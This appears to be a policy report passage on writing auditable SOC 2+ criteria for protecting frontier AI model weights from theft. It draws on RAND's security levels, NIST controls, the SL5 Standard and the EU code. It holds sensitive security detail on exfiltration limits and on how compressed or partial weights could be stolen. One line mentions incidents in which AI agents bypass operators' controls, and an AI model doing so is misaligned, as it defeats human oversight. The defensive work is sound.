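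The AICPA's proposed attestation standards would apply to engagements that begin on or after 15 June 2029. Bramwell (2026) reported in *AICPA Seeks Public Comment on Proposed Updates to Attestation Standards* that the board expected to adopt them in 2027. GAO (2026), the audit office of the US Congress, had no significant objection to the 2029 date as long as the board issues the final text by 30 June 2027. GAO's letter was one of 23 responses, according to the AICPA's *Summary of comments on proposed SSAEs on attest and sustainability* (2026). The board discussed the responses in August and had issued no final standard by 22 August, according to Bright Defense. An auditor could adopt the new section 205 early, but only together with the new section 105. Any examination of weight security in the next two years will therefore probably follow the current rules.

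### How RAND built its levels

RAND started from attacks and worked towards defences. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories that range from running unauthorized code to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. RAND included an attack if there was evidence of real-world use, if several experts said that undisclosed cases existed, or if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely.

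RAND then asked experts to rate how feasible each attack was for each of its five categories of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The scores are for a single operation against an average technology company with roughly SL1 defences. An attack counts as a success if it directly helps the attacker reach the weights, even if it does not reach them on its own. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so the published scores are rough averages, which RAND calls a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion.

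RAND used the scores to place most measures, putting each at the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 on the attack that the measure counters. Eight of the 38 attacks score 1 for the three weaker categories of attacker and higher for at least one of the two strongest, so a system built only to SL3 does not need specific measures against them. RAND then revised the lists in further rounds with experts, without following a formula, partly to add overlapping defences in case one failed.

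RAND calls the resulting lists benchmarks. It estimates that they are the minimum for each level, but says they are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and expects they will need correction. They are meant to inform a security team's decisions, not replace them. One SL3 measure is to implement NIST SP 800-171, the US government's security requirements for contractors that hold sensitive unclassified information, but RAND adds that this does not turn its own list into a standard.

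An auditor can still use the measures despite this caveat. The AICPA's test concerns the quality of the criteria, and good criteria can come from a document written for another purpose. But nobody could fairly present the result as RAND's own standard, and whoever adapted the measures would be responsible for it.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. At SL3 they disagreed about details. Some wanted the level slightly stricter or looser overall, and others wanted to add or remove a few measures. They disagreed much more deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, and others thought such a limit unnecessary or unworkable.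 Someone writing SL3 criteria could therefore defend them as a reasonable summary of expert opinion, but that defence would be much weaker at SL4.

### Which measures an auditor could use

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it, so criteria for SL3 would also have to cover SL1 and SL2. The table below sorts the main measures that RAND adds at SL3 and SL4 by whether two auditors could test them and agree on the result. The grouping is a judgement based on RAND's wording.

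| Measure | Level | Usable as a criterion? | Reason, or what has to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two people approve every update to sensitive code | SL3 | Nearly as written | The author has to list which code is sensitive |
| At most 100 people can run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 can work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 can copy them | SL3 | Nearly as written | The auditor can count the accounts |
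| Staff install critical updates within two days on personal devices and seven on production systems | SL3 | Nearly as written | Systems record the dates |
| Two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every public route to the machines | SL3 | Nearly as written | The auditor can walk the routes |
| At least 24 hours between proposing and approving a change to the code that gives access to the weights | SL4 | Nearly as written | RAND offers 24 hours as an example, so the author has to fix it |
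| No phones, laptops or USB sticks in or near the protected area | SL4 | Nearly as written | The author has to define "near" |
| Staff use the weights only through software that reduces the risk of copying | SL3 | After rewriting | List the permitted types of software and their limits |
| An elite outside team with substantial funding attacks the system | SL3 | After rewriting | Set the team's qualifications, working days and starting access |
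| Effective decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights, raise an alarm | SL3 | After rewriting | Specify the decoy and a drill; many experts doubt that decoys work |
| Hardware caps the data leaving the protected area, for example at 5 percent of the weights' size a year | SL4 | After rewriting | Fix the number, which RAND says needs more research |
| Security takes priority over the company's other goals | SL4 | After rewriting | Require a written veto for the security team and a record of its use |
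| The system would probably stop the attackers in the level's definition | SL3, SL4 | No | States an outcome |
| Independent layers of defence (two at SL3, four at SL4), each secure even if all the others fail | SL3, SL4 | No | States an outcome, although an auditor can confirm that someone tested each layer |
| Chips that keep the weights encrypted outside a sealed area and resist physical tampering | SL4 | No | In mid-2024, AI chips with the sealed area did not resist physical attacks |
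| A source-code audit of all hardware, confirming that it is secure | SL4 | No | RAND found a large gap for AI chips and network cards |

Rewriting some of RAND's recommendations as criteria would take more than adding a number. One of its suggestions for SL3 is to let researchers run any code they like on the weights, inside a system that limits how much data comes out. RAND suggests a limit of 1 percent of the weights' size per year across all users, but also suggests that each researcher could have 1 GB of output a month, with about 50 accounts. For a 1 TB model, the first limit would allow 10 GB a year and the second 600 GB, or 60 percent of the weights. RAND offers these figures as illustrations, and a thief would need to control most of the accounts to take that much, but whoever writes the criterion would still have to choose between the two limits.

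Missing technology is a bigger obstacle at SL4. The sealed-chip measure, confidential computing, keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor that runs only approved code. RAND recommends it "when available" because its experts agreed overwhelmingly on its importance. Auditors cannot apply that condition consistently, since one firm might regard an early version as available and another might not. If the criteria left the measure out, readers could reasonably call them incomplete. SL4 may also be hard to meet for developers that rent computing power, because RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot isolate the weights as strictly as SL4 requires.

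Someone could write a set of SL3 audit criteria today from existing measures, except for the level's definition and the claim that each layer would hold alone. Companies can replace that claim with a requirement to test each layer separately.

### One measure, from recommendation to test

RAND's SL3 rule on copying weights needs only modest rewriting to serve as an audit criterion. It covers the "intentional and authorized copying of the full weights", for example to set up a new data centre. RAND recommends "per-instance approval by multiple people, including a key executive stakeholder" such as the chief information security officer. Each approval covers "a predetermined and pre-approved number of copies", which have to stay within the company's access control system. The company also monitors and records the copying.

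An author could turn this into the following criterion:

> The company copies the weights of a covered model only after at least two people other than the requester approve the copy. One of them is the chief information security officer or a named deputy. The approval states the number of copies, their destinations and the reason. Every destination is within the company's access control system. The company records every copy in a log that the approvers cannot edit.

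This criterion changes "multiple people" to two and bars the person who requests a copy from approving it. The company would have to list its covered models. The criterion also needs to define a copy, because "the full weights" could exclude compressed or partial copies. Developers can store weights at lower precision, which makes the files much smaller, and RAND notes that models still perform decently at four bits per weight and that even a quarter of some models' weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities. If the criterion covered only complete, full-precision copies, an engineer could move a compressed version without approval. A better definition would cover any file or set of files with more than 1 percent of a model's weights, at any precision. That threshold is also a judgement, since RAND says it is unclear whether such a small share is useful to anyone.

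The author could also add points of focus, as the AICPA does for its own criteria:

- The company's list of approved copies matches what a search of its network finds.
- The copying tool refuses requests that lack approval, including requests from system administrators.
- Backups and the intermediate versions saved during training have approvals of their own.
- One approval can cover many servers if it states how many.

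The last point keeps the rule workable, because a company that serves a popular model may load the weights onto hundreds of machines, and its security chief cannot approve each one separately.

The company then needs a control that meets the criterion. For example, it could encrypt the weights and keep the keys in a separate service. When an engineer asks to copy the weights to a new cluster, the service waits for digital approvals from the security chief and one other person. It then releases keys for the stated number of machines and writes an entry to a log that nobody can edit.

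In a Type 2 examination, the auditor would test this control over the whole period. The list of copies should come from the storage system's logs, because a copy that bypassed the approval service would not appear in the service's records. If the logs showed 60 copies in a year, the auditor might select 25 and check each for two valid approvals, the right number of machines and an approved destination. The auditor would also ask an administrator to try copying a dummy file without approval, and would check who could change the service's settings. If one of the 25 copies had only one approval, the report would list it as an exception.

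This criterion does not cover thieves who exploit a software flaw to take the weights, because they do not use the approval service. Other criteria, including the limits on outgoing data and the search for unauthorized copies, would have to cover them.

### Why "meets SL3" cannot be the criterion

According to O'Reilly's *Definitions of Terms*, the auditor in an assertion-based examination needs enough evidence to draw reasonable conclusions about management's own evaluation. If the criterion were "meets SL3", management would have to assert that its system would probably stop a criminal gang or a dishonest employee, and the auditor would have to find evidence for that prediction even though such an attack may never happen.

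There is little evidence on whether SL3 measures would stop SL3 attackers. A year without a known theft might mean that the defences worked, that nobody tried, or that nobody noticed. RAND's feasibility scores describe attacks on an average company with SL1 defences, so they do not estimate how often SL3 attackers would defeat SL3 measures. RAND based its levels on expert judgement and past attacks and did not test a complete SL3 system. Two careful auditors could disagree about whether the same company met SL3, so the criterion is not measurable.

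An ordinary SOC 2 opinion covers the company's promises to customers, so auditors already judge outcomes to some extent. A developer could promise its customers that it would protect the weights against SL3 attackers, and the auditor would then have to judge the controls against that promise. But the auditor would still have to guess what those attackers, ten experienced professionals with $1 million, could do, whereas an auditor can check a promise about backups or response times against what happened.

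Hiring such a team would give better evidence. If attackers with that budget spent several months on the system and failed, readers would learn something they couldn't learn from a list of controls. But the result would apply only to one team on one occasion. The developer could include it in the report as added subject matter, with the team's budget, access and findings, without claiming that the system met SL3.

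"The company operates these listed measures" works as a criterion because an auditor can check each measure against records, settings and direct observation. However, the auditor's opinion then no longer covers which attackers the company could withstand. A reader who wants to know whether a criminal gang could steal the weights has to trust the list author's judgement that the measures are good enough. A company could meet every item and still lose its weights through a route the list doesn't cover.

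The list also makes it harder to accept good alternatives. RAND says a company's best setup may differ from the benchmark, and allows security teams to replace some of its suggested ways of restricting access. If the criteria name one method, a developer that uses a stronger one instead fails. If they add "or an equivalent measure", the auditor has to decide what is equivalent, which makes the criterion harder to measure. A workable compromise might allow substitutes only if the company explains in its system description how the substitute counters the same attack, so that readers can judge it.

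Readers would learn little from a count of the measures a company met. RAND's experts agreed more on which measures belonged at each level than on which contributed most to security. If a company met 58 of 60 criteria, the two failures might be trivial or might leave the weights exposed, so readers would have to look at what failed.

Audit criteria could restore part of the link to the attacker by using RAND's 38 attacks. One criterion could require the company to list the controls that counter each attack that scored above 1 for SL3 attackers or weaker ones. The auditor would then check that the list covered every such attack and that the controls worked. This would catch a company that had excellent software defences but no controls against bribery. It would not show that the controls would hold against a skilled team, but it is probably as close as an auditor's opinion can come to RAND's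 definition.

### Whether the list would go out of date

Attackers can change their methods in a week, while a published list of criteria might change once a year or less. A company could keep passing the examination after its controls had stopped working against attackers, and its managers might spend money on the listed measures when the main threats lay elsewhere. RAND acknowledges that general security frameworks have moved away from fixed levels, and that an overly prescriptive framework can distract an organization from its own needs. It also expects its AI-specific recommendations to change quickly, and says its feasibility scores probably underestimate the threat because states keep their best methods secret for years.

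RAND's measures go out of date at very different speeds. Rules on software versions and password strength respond to what attackers can currently do, so they need frequent revision. Cutting the number of people who can copy the weights, keeping fewer copies and limiting the data that can leave a building do not depend on knowing the thief's method. A thief who exploits an unknown software flaw still has to get a very large file out through a connection that limits outgoing data. These longer-lasting measures are central to RAND's SL3, which mainly aims to reduce the number of places an attacker can attack.

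Criteria can also require the company to look for new threats. RAND's SL3 includes continuous penetration testing and a skilled outside team with access to the system's design, its code and employee credentials. If a criterion requires the company to hire such a team every year and fix the problems it finds, the examination covers current attack methods even when the criteria are old. The auditor would check the team's qualifications, the scope of its work and whether the company had fixed the problems.

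This reply is fairly strong for SL3, where the attackers are criminals and insiders whose methods a good commercial team can imitate. It is weaker for SL4, where RAND wants the outside team to have a proven record against capable foreign intelligence services. Few such teams exist, and even they may not know the methods a state has kept secret.

Limits on outgoing data are among the slower-ageing measures, but they depend on the weights of frontier models being very large. RAND warns that the approach may become untenable if much smaller models gain dangerous capabilities. Whoever writes the criteria should therefore set the limits as a share of each model's size, leave a wide margin for compression, and review them whenever the developer releases a smaller model with similar abilities.

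## What government guidance and control catalogues offer as ready-made criteria

Anyone writing criteria for model weights can also borrow from relevant controls and advice published by government agencies, a cloud-security nonprofit and a task force of AI security specialists. None of these texts could serve as a complete set of weight criteria today. NIST's SP 800-53 has the wording that security auditors know best, and the SL5 Standard, which adapts it to AI, is the most specific about weights. Both leave important numbers unspecified.

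### SP 800-53 and the idea of an overlay

SP 800-53 contains more than a thousand controls and "enhancements", which make a control stricter. Each has a code. For example, AC-3 requires a system to enforce its access rules, and the enhancement AC-3(2) adds approval by two people. The catalogue is final, and NIST last revised it in August 2025.

NIST SP 800-53 has no control written for model weights, and many of its controls have blanks that each organization fills in. AC-3(2), for example, requires two people to approve whichever commands or actions the organization lists. One company could list copying model weights and another could list changing employees' bank details, and both would meet the control. If the blanks are left open, the catalogue is neither measurable nor complete as criteria for protecting weights, and if the developer fills them in itself, the resulting criteria are not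 objective.

NIST also sets low, moderate and high baselines of controls. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) lists the high baseline as one of several suitable starting points for protecting unreleased weights, and also points to SC-28, the control on protecting stored information. But even the high baseline leaves out AC-3(2), on requiring two people to approve an action, and SC-7(10), on preventing data exfiltration. A developer could therefore meet the whole baseline and still let a single engineer copy the weights without anyone else's approval.

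An overlay can close such gaps. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay's author can select controls from the catalogue, modify them, add guidance and set values for the blanks, all for one type of system. An overlay for weights could state that AC-3(2) applies to every copy, export or decryption of the weights. If someone independent of the developer writes the overlay, the developer also cannot set its own pass mark.

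### How far NIST's overlays for AI have got

NIST began such a project, called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), in August 2025. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the agency renamed it COSIS on 20 October 2026 because an executive order now requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST did not change its earlier documents, so most readers will find the project under its old name.

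Four of the project's five proposed use cases concern organizations that use AI, such as a company that adapts a language model or runs AI agents. The fifth is for AI developers and matters most for weights. NIST proposes to map SP 800-53 to two of its other documents for this overlay. SP 800-218A covers secure software development for generative AI and identifies the parts of a model that most need protection, and the draft AI 800-1 covers the risk that people misuse powerful models.

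NIST is well behind schedule in drafting the overlays. It first aimed to publish a draft early in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it issued an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI (NIST, 2026) and moved the target for the first public drafts to between April and June. The outline was still the newest overlay document on the project page when NIST updated the page in October 2026. The developer overlay, numbered IR 8605C, is the fourth of five planned publications. NIST intends to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources, so a developer planning an examination for that year cannot count on having the developer overlay.

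Judging by the outline, each overlay entry will probably identify the control, the stage of the model's life it applies to, any assumptions, the changes NIST has made and the type of attack the control addresses. NIST included a table of eleven sample controls, among them SC-7(10). It planned to add explanatory discussion to all eleven, but to recommend a value for the blanks in only one, the control on vulnerability scanning. It did not plan to change the wording of any requirement.

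NIST offered the table only as an illustration. If the developer overlay follows the same pattern, however, it will contain useful advice about stopping weight theft but few numbers that an auditor could test. The advice would work like the AICPA's points of focus.

NIST assumes the organization has already put the moderate baseline in place. That assumption is reasonable for the two examples in the outline, a system that predicts equipment failures and one that screens job applicants. It fits frontier weights poorly, because their theft could cause severe harm far beyond the company. NIST has asked for comments on the assumption and intends to revisit it.

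### Advice that auditors cannot test

NIST's Cyber AI Profile applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. NIST released a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026, with an initial public draft to follow, according to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*. The profile's three themes are securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. The draft proposes a priority from 1 to 3 for each outcome in the framework.

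Betancourt (2026) notes in *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* that the profile consists of recommended considerations, not particular requirements. A company can consider a recommendation and reject it, so an auditor cannot find it in breach. The profile could still help someone writing criteria for weight security check that they cover every important area.

US security agencies addressed weights more directly in *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which the National Security Agency (NSA) published in April 2024 with the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from four allied countries. In a short passage on protecting weights, the agencies recommend hardening the interfaces through which software accesses the weights, protecting the storage hardware where feasible, and isolating the weights aggressively, for example in a separate enclave.

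These principles are sound, and the advice on isolation resembles RAND's. But two auditors could easily disagree about whether a company had isolated its weights "aggressively" or whether a hardware protection was feasible. The agencies also wrote mainly for organizations that run AI systems built by others, so the guidance doesn't cover the training clusters and research copies that a frontier developer has to protect.

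In October 2026 NIST, the NSA and CISA added ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents bypass their operators' controls during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. SOC 2+ criteria on incident response could draw on these practices, but they concern agents' behaviour more than the theft of weights.

### The SL5 Standard

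*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed overlay for weights so far. Version 0.1, a preliminary draft from March 2026, assumes the attacker in RAND's SL5, a top-priority operation by a leading state. It adapts 43 controls from 10 of the families into which NIST groups its controls. It also sets requirements for buildings, based on US intelligence rules for rooms where staff handle secret material.

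The draft is meant to let developers reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Chips and buildings take years to design, so the draft starts with measures that developers have to plan early. It deliberately omits most ordinary controls, and later versions will map the standard to the Pentagon's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret data. For now, a developer could meet all 43 controls and still have serious gaps elsewhere, so the draft fails the completeness test.

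The design centres on "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines that hold the weights. The enclaves sit inside a larger network with no connection to the outside world. Only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed can run in an enclave, and experiments that AI models write and run themselves take place outside it. Each enclave occupies a single building, and no network links one enclave directly to another.

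An auditor could test some of the controls almost as written. For example, links between buildings must pass through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, and both devices must hold a specified US government validation. At least two authorized people must be present at all times in the most protected areas. Staff in the most sensitive jobs go through a new background check every 13 months.

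Other controls are much less precise. Ten of the 43 mainly direct the company to apply NIST SP 800-161, a separate publication on supply-chain risk. Some require technology that developers cannot yet buy. For example, one requires AI chips to block the host computer from reading their memory without relying on the host for that protection, but on Nvidia's Blackwell chips the protection depends on the host's processor. Another control requires the company to screen all outside data for content designed to manipulate its models, although the catalogue describes the best available methods as insufficient against sophisticated attackers. An auditor could confirm that the company ran the screening, but not that it worked.

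Under the standard, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies its buildings. The authors leave open whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. A service auditor would add some independence, but an accounting firm would have to hire specialists to judge measures such as shielding against radio signals.

The standard also fits awkwardly into SOC 2, which covers systems that provide a service, because a network with no outside connections cannot serve customers over the internet. The standard is meant mainly for a developer that is close to automating its AI research and earns more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. An examination against this standard would cover the internal system, and any copy of the weights used to serve customers would need separate criteria.

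### From an SP 800-53 control to an audit test

SC-7(10) in SP 800-53 needs further work before an auditor can test against it. It requires an organization to prevent the exfiltration (unauthorized removal) of information and to test its defences at a frequency it chooses. As a criterion, the first requirement has the same flaw as "meets SL3", because it states an outcome. The second is testable once the organization sets the frequency.

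Thiergart and colleagues specify a mechanism rather than an outcome. Hardware limits how fast data can leave each weight enclave, so that stealing the weights would take impractically long even if nobody noticed the attempt. Larger transfers have to go on encrypted physical media. The limit depends on the size of the model and the company's view of the threat. Thiergart and colleagues leave its value as an open question and do not set a frequency for the tests.

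The limit is hard to set because a thief doesn't need all the data. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 TB at 16 bits per weight. A limit of 5 percent of that size a year, RAND's example for SL4, would let out 100 GB a year, so stealing the full file would take 20 years. A version compressed to four bits per weight would be 500 GB and take five years to steal. A quarter of that version, which by RAND's account might be enough to be dangerous for some models, would take 15 months.

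A limit of 1 percent would stretch those 15 months to about six years. It would also cap everything leaving the enclave at about 630 bytes a second, or roughly 160 tokens of text. A company running thousands of AI agents in an enclave would produce far more. The paper suggests removing the model's reasoning from its answers before they leave, or sending out only summaries and high-level plans for experiments. Whether a developer could work this way is partly a business question, which an author outside the company would struggle to answer.

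Once the author has chosen the numbers, the criterion could read:

> Hardware on every outbound connection limits the data that can leave the company's weight enclaves. In any 12-month period, the total leaving all enclaves that hold a given model stays below 1 percent of that model's size at 16 bits per weight. At least every three months, the company tests the limit by trying to exceed it.

The total covers all enclaves because a thief could take a different part of the same model from each one. If three enclaves each had their own 1 percent limit, 3 percent could leave every year.

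In a Type 2 examination, the auditor could then carry out these tests:

- compare the company's list of enclaves with a search of its storage systems, to find weights held elsewhere;
- trace the cables and network settings of each enclave, to confirm that every outbound connection passes through the limiting hardware;
- watch staff send dummy data at a higher rate, and measure how much arrives;
- add up the recorded outbound traffic for the year and compare it with the limit;
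- inspect every change to the limiting hardware, including who approved it;
- select a sample of transfers on physical media and check that each was approved and encrypted.

The last test matters because a 2 TB file fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. If engineers could carry drives out freely, the network limit would protect very little.

If a technician switched off the limit for six hours during repairs, the auditor would report an exception. The lapse might be serious enough for a qualified opinion, because six hours at one gigabit per second is enough to move 2.7 TB, more than the whole model. But the auditor would be less able to tell whether a foreign state had tampered with the limiting hardware before the company bought it, which an SL5 attacker might well try.

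### What the AI Controls Matrix covers

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA)'s AI Controls Matrix is the easiest of these texts to use in an examination today, because accountants can already audit against it under the STAR scheme. The CSA's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) lists steps for auditors to follow at companies that develop and train models.

Two of these steps would help with weights. Under A&A-02, which requires an independent assessment every year, the auditor confirms that the assessment covers the training environments as well as the systems that serve customers. This would catch a training cluster that management could leave out of an ordinary SOC 2 examination. Under AIS-04, on secure development, the auditor obtains a complete inventory of the company's models and checks it against records of training jobs, which should reveal any model the company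 trained but left off the list.

Under AIS-04, the auditor also verifies that the company signs its weights, tracks their versions and validates them before use. A signature shows that nobody has altered a file, but it does not stop a thief from copying it. AIS-08 addresses theft more directly, since auditors check that the company's measures for securing its interfaces include protection against theft. However, the control itself only requires processes and technical measures "to secure APIs", the interfaces through which other software uses the model.

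The matrix is about as measurable as the trust services criteria and, like them, does not specify an attacker. It also does not limit how many people may copy the weights or how much data may leave. A clean opinion on the matrix alone would therefore show that a developer manages its models carefully, but its protections could still be well below SL3.

### The EU's code and the US defence law

The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its security measures apply to the most capable models. Each developer sets a security goal that specifies which attackers its measures should stop, including at least insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. This minimum is close to RAND's description of SL3.

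The code is unusually specific about weights that a developer has not made public. The developer keeps a register of every device and location where it stores them, encrypts them in storage and in transit, and reviews who has access at least every six months. An auditor could test all of these measures, but others are looser, such as confidential computing "as appropriate". A developer can also replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, so the auditor would have to judge whether the replacement does so.

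The code exempts a model if another model with publicly available weights is more capable. This is sensible policy because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. An audit, though, would need a definition of how to compare the two models, and the result could change if a new open-weight model came out during the examination period. With that definition and a few numbers added, the code would be a good base for criteria at about SL3, and European regulators already know it.

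In the United States, Congress has required a security framework for the AI that the military buys. The requirement became law on 18 December 2025, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies. The section directs the Secretary of Defense to develop the framework, weigh the costs of security requirements against their benefits, and work with companies and universities. The framework must cover both cybersecurity and physical security, according to Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025).

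In *CMMC for AI*, Ferraro interprets the section as covering AI that the Pentagon acquires. The title refers to CMMC, the Pentagon's existing scheme for certifying its contractors' cybersecurity. On that reading, the framework could apply to a frontier developer through a defence contract, although AGORA classifies the section as applying mainly to the government. No public text of the framework is known, so nobody can yet judge whether it would make suitable criteria. A developer with Pentagon contracts would have good reason to wait for it before paying for criteria of its own.

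### What a mapping can and cannot prove

An author who borrows from several of these texts will need mappings between them, and some already exist between SP 800-53 and the trust services criteria. The AICPA's mapping lists 385 pairs of a criterion and a control. The independent mapping in Open Security Architecture's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* includes only 135 of those pairs, or 35 percent.

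The two mappings differ partly because they were made for different purposes. The AICPA listed every related control, while Open Security Architecture looked for the controls that would help a company meet each criterion. Neither number is the correct one. Open Security Architecture had AI models rate each of the 61 criteria three times, independently, and kept a control if at least two of the three ratings included it. Because the raters were AI models working from the same texts, they may have made the same mistakes.

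A mapping shows that two requirements deal with the same subject, but a company that meets one may not meet the other. For example, CC6.7, the trust services criterion on moving and removing information, could reasonably be paired with SC-7(10). A company could satisfy CC6.7 by encrypting its file transfers and controlling the use of USB sticks, and still have no limit on how much data can leave an enclave. Its auditor would not have tested for one.

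Meeting a specific control also does not establish that the related SOC 2 criterion is met. A hardware limit on outgoing data, for example, satisfies only part of CC6.7, which also applies to information that employees carry on laptops. NIST warns against assuming that two requirements are equivalent because a table links them, since mappings can be subjective and are not always one-to-one.

Mappings can also contain plain errors. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* compares 243 requirements in the matrix with SP 800-53. It estimates that SP 800-53 covers 74.4 percent of each requirement on average and rates 37 as fully covered. But its entry for AIS-09, "Output Validation", describes signing models and detecting changes to their weights, whereas output validation means checking what a model produces. Anyone relying on that entry to find the matrix's requirements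 on weights would look in the wrong place.

In a SOC 2+ examination, a mapping is therefore best used to plan the work. The auditor cannot treat a clean result for a trust services criterion as evidence that the company meets the added requirement mapped to it.

### How the texts compare

A developer that wanted criteria soon could take the wording of individual controls from SP 800-53 and the SL5 Standard, the list of weight protections from the EU's code, and the scope rules from the AI Controls Matrix. In the table, "ready to attest" means an auditor could use the text as weight criteria without rewriting it.

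| Text | Author | Status | How specific about weights | Attacker assumed | Ready to attest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53 | NIST | Final, revised August 2025 | No controls written for weights | None | No, the blanks need filling in |
| COSAiS overlay for AI developers | NIST | Proposed, no draft | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| Cyber AI Profile | NIST | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | Low | None | No, it gives considerations |
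| *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | NSA, CISA, FBI and allied agencies | Published April 2024 | A short passage of principles | None | No, the wording is too loose |
| SL5 Standard | SL5 Task Force | Version 0.1, March 2026 | Very high, but the key limit is missing | A leading state's top-priority operation | No, though parts are usable |
| AI Controls Matrix | Cloud Security Alliance | Version 1.1, June 2026 | Moderate, with more on tampering than on theft | None | Yes, but with no set strength of protection |
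| Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI | Independent experts, for the EU | Published July 2025 | High | Set by the developer, at least non-state attackers and insiders | Partly, after some rewriting |
| Framework under section 1513 | US Department of Defense | Required by law, no known text | Unknown | Unknown | No |

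## Who would write and maintain the criteria

Someone still has to choose the numbers that the existing texts leave blank, such as how much data may leave a weight enclave each year. No organization has publicly taken on that job for SOC 2+ examinations of model weights. The most workable arrangement is probably for a security body to write the requirements and an accounting body to turn them into criteria that auditors can test. Accountants already use this arrangement to examine the companies that issue web certificates.

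### What an author needs

Writing criteria for weight security takes more security expertise than writing a general audit standard. For example, an author who didn't know that developers compress weights to four bits could set an output limit that looked strict but let a usable copy out within months. The author also needs people who know what auditors can test, since security engineers often write goals where an auditor needs a number or a record to check.

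Public drafting lets outsiders find mistakes before auditors rely on the text. For example, RAND published its figures, so any reader can see that two of its suggested limits on output conflict. It also makes the auditor's job easier, because the attestation standards normally let an auditor presume that criteria are suitable if a recognized body of experts issued them after an open process. If a company or a private group wrote the criteria, the auditor has to look harder at whether they are suitable.

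Whoever writes the criteria should be independent of the companies they apply to, since a developer would be tempted to set limits that it already meets. Someone has to pay for staff to revise the criteria when attacks or models change, and to date each version so that readers know which one the auditor used. The writer also needs a way to keep private any details that would help an attacker, without hiding the whole standard.

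### The AICPA and its open drafts

The AICPA's Assurance Services Executive Committee is the natural candidate on the accounting side to write and maintain the criteria, because it already issues the trust services criteria. In autumn 2026, the AICPA released two drafts relevant to SOC 2 for comment.

The AICPA announced a revision of the trust services criteria on 28 October, according to its news release as reposted by Targeted News Service. The revision would merge overlapping criteria, drop some and add others (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). New points of focus cover how companies govern AI, monitor their models, look after training data and disclose which outputs AI produced. Others cover manipulated prompts, data poisoning and the risks of automated decisions. None of these points addresses the theft of model weights. Data poisoning, for instance,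 means corrupting the data a model learns from, which a thief does not need to do to copy the weights.

A company can meet a criterion without following every point of focus under it, but points of focus still influence what companies do. When the AICPA revised them in 2022, EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) warned that companies might have to change their controls and disclosures. A point of focus under CC6.1 that named model weights as an asset to protect would therefore have some practical effect, although it would not specify how capable an attacker the controls must withstand. The AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027, so a developer or a security group could propose adding this point of focus.

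The second draft concerns the description criteria, which govern what management has to disclose about its system. *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reported the draft on 17 November. It is unclear whether it contains anything specific to AI. It could matter more for weights than the first draft, because management can currently leave a training cluster out of the description without saying so. If the AICPA required a company to say where it keeps other copies of any model used in the service, readers would learn of those copies even if the auditor did not test them.

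The AICPA goes years between full revisions of its Trust Services Criteria. It issued the previous draft on 19 September 2016, according to IAS Plus' *AICPA Proposed Revision of Trust Services Criteria* (2017). Companies had to use the resulting criteria for periods ending on or after 16 December 2018, as Schneider Downs explains, so the change took 27 months to become compulsory. If the AICPA approves the new draft, it will apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, and companies may adopt it early. That pace suits general rules about access and encryption, but not a limit on outgoing data that a new compression method could make obsolete.

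The AICPA can work faster on a narrow subject such as stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar, because the issuer holds assets to back them. *A&A Focus recap* (Arman, 2025) lists the AICPA's draft on controls over stablecoin operations among the topics for June 2025, and by the following spring the Journal of Accountancy was promoting a podcast on the updated criteria. This is a useful precedent for weights, since a stablecoin issuer also has secrets to protect, including the cryptographic keys that let it create new tokens. But the first stablecoins had been trading for about ten years by then, and checking whether a company holds the assets it claims to hold is traditional accounting work, unlike judging whether a foreign intelligence service could tamper with a network card.

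The people who write the AICPA's criteria mostly come from firms that sell the examinations. *Panel on SOC 2 and SOC 2+ Assurance Services* (Boritz, Bagranoff and colleagues, 2025) lists among its speakers the chair of the AICPA's Trust Services Working Group, who is a partner at Eisner Advisory Group, and the working group's retired chair, from EY. These firms earn more when more companies want examinations, so they have some reason to prefer criteria that are quick to test and not too hard to pass. They are still much less tied to AI developers than the developers' own trade body would be.

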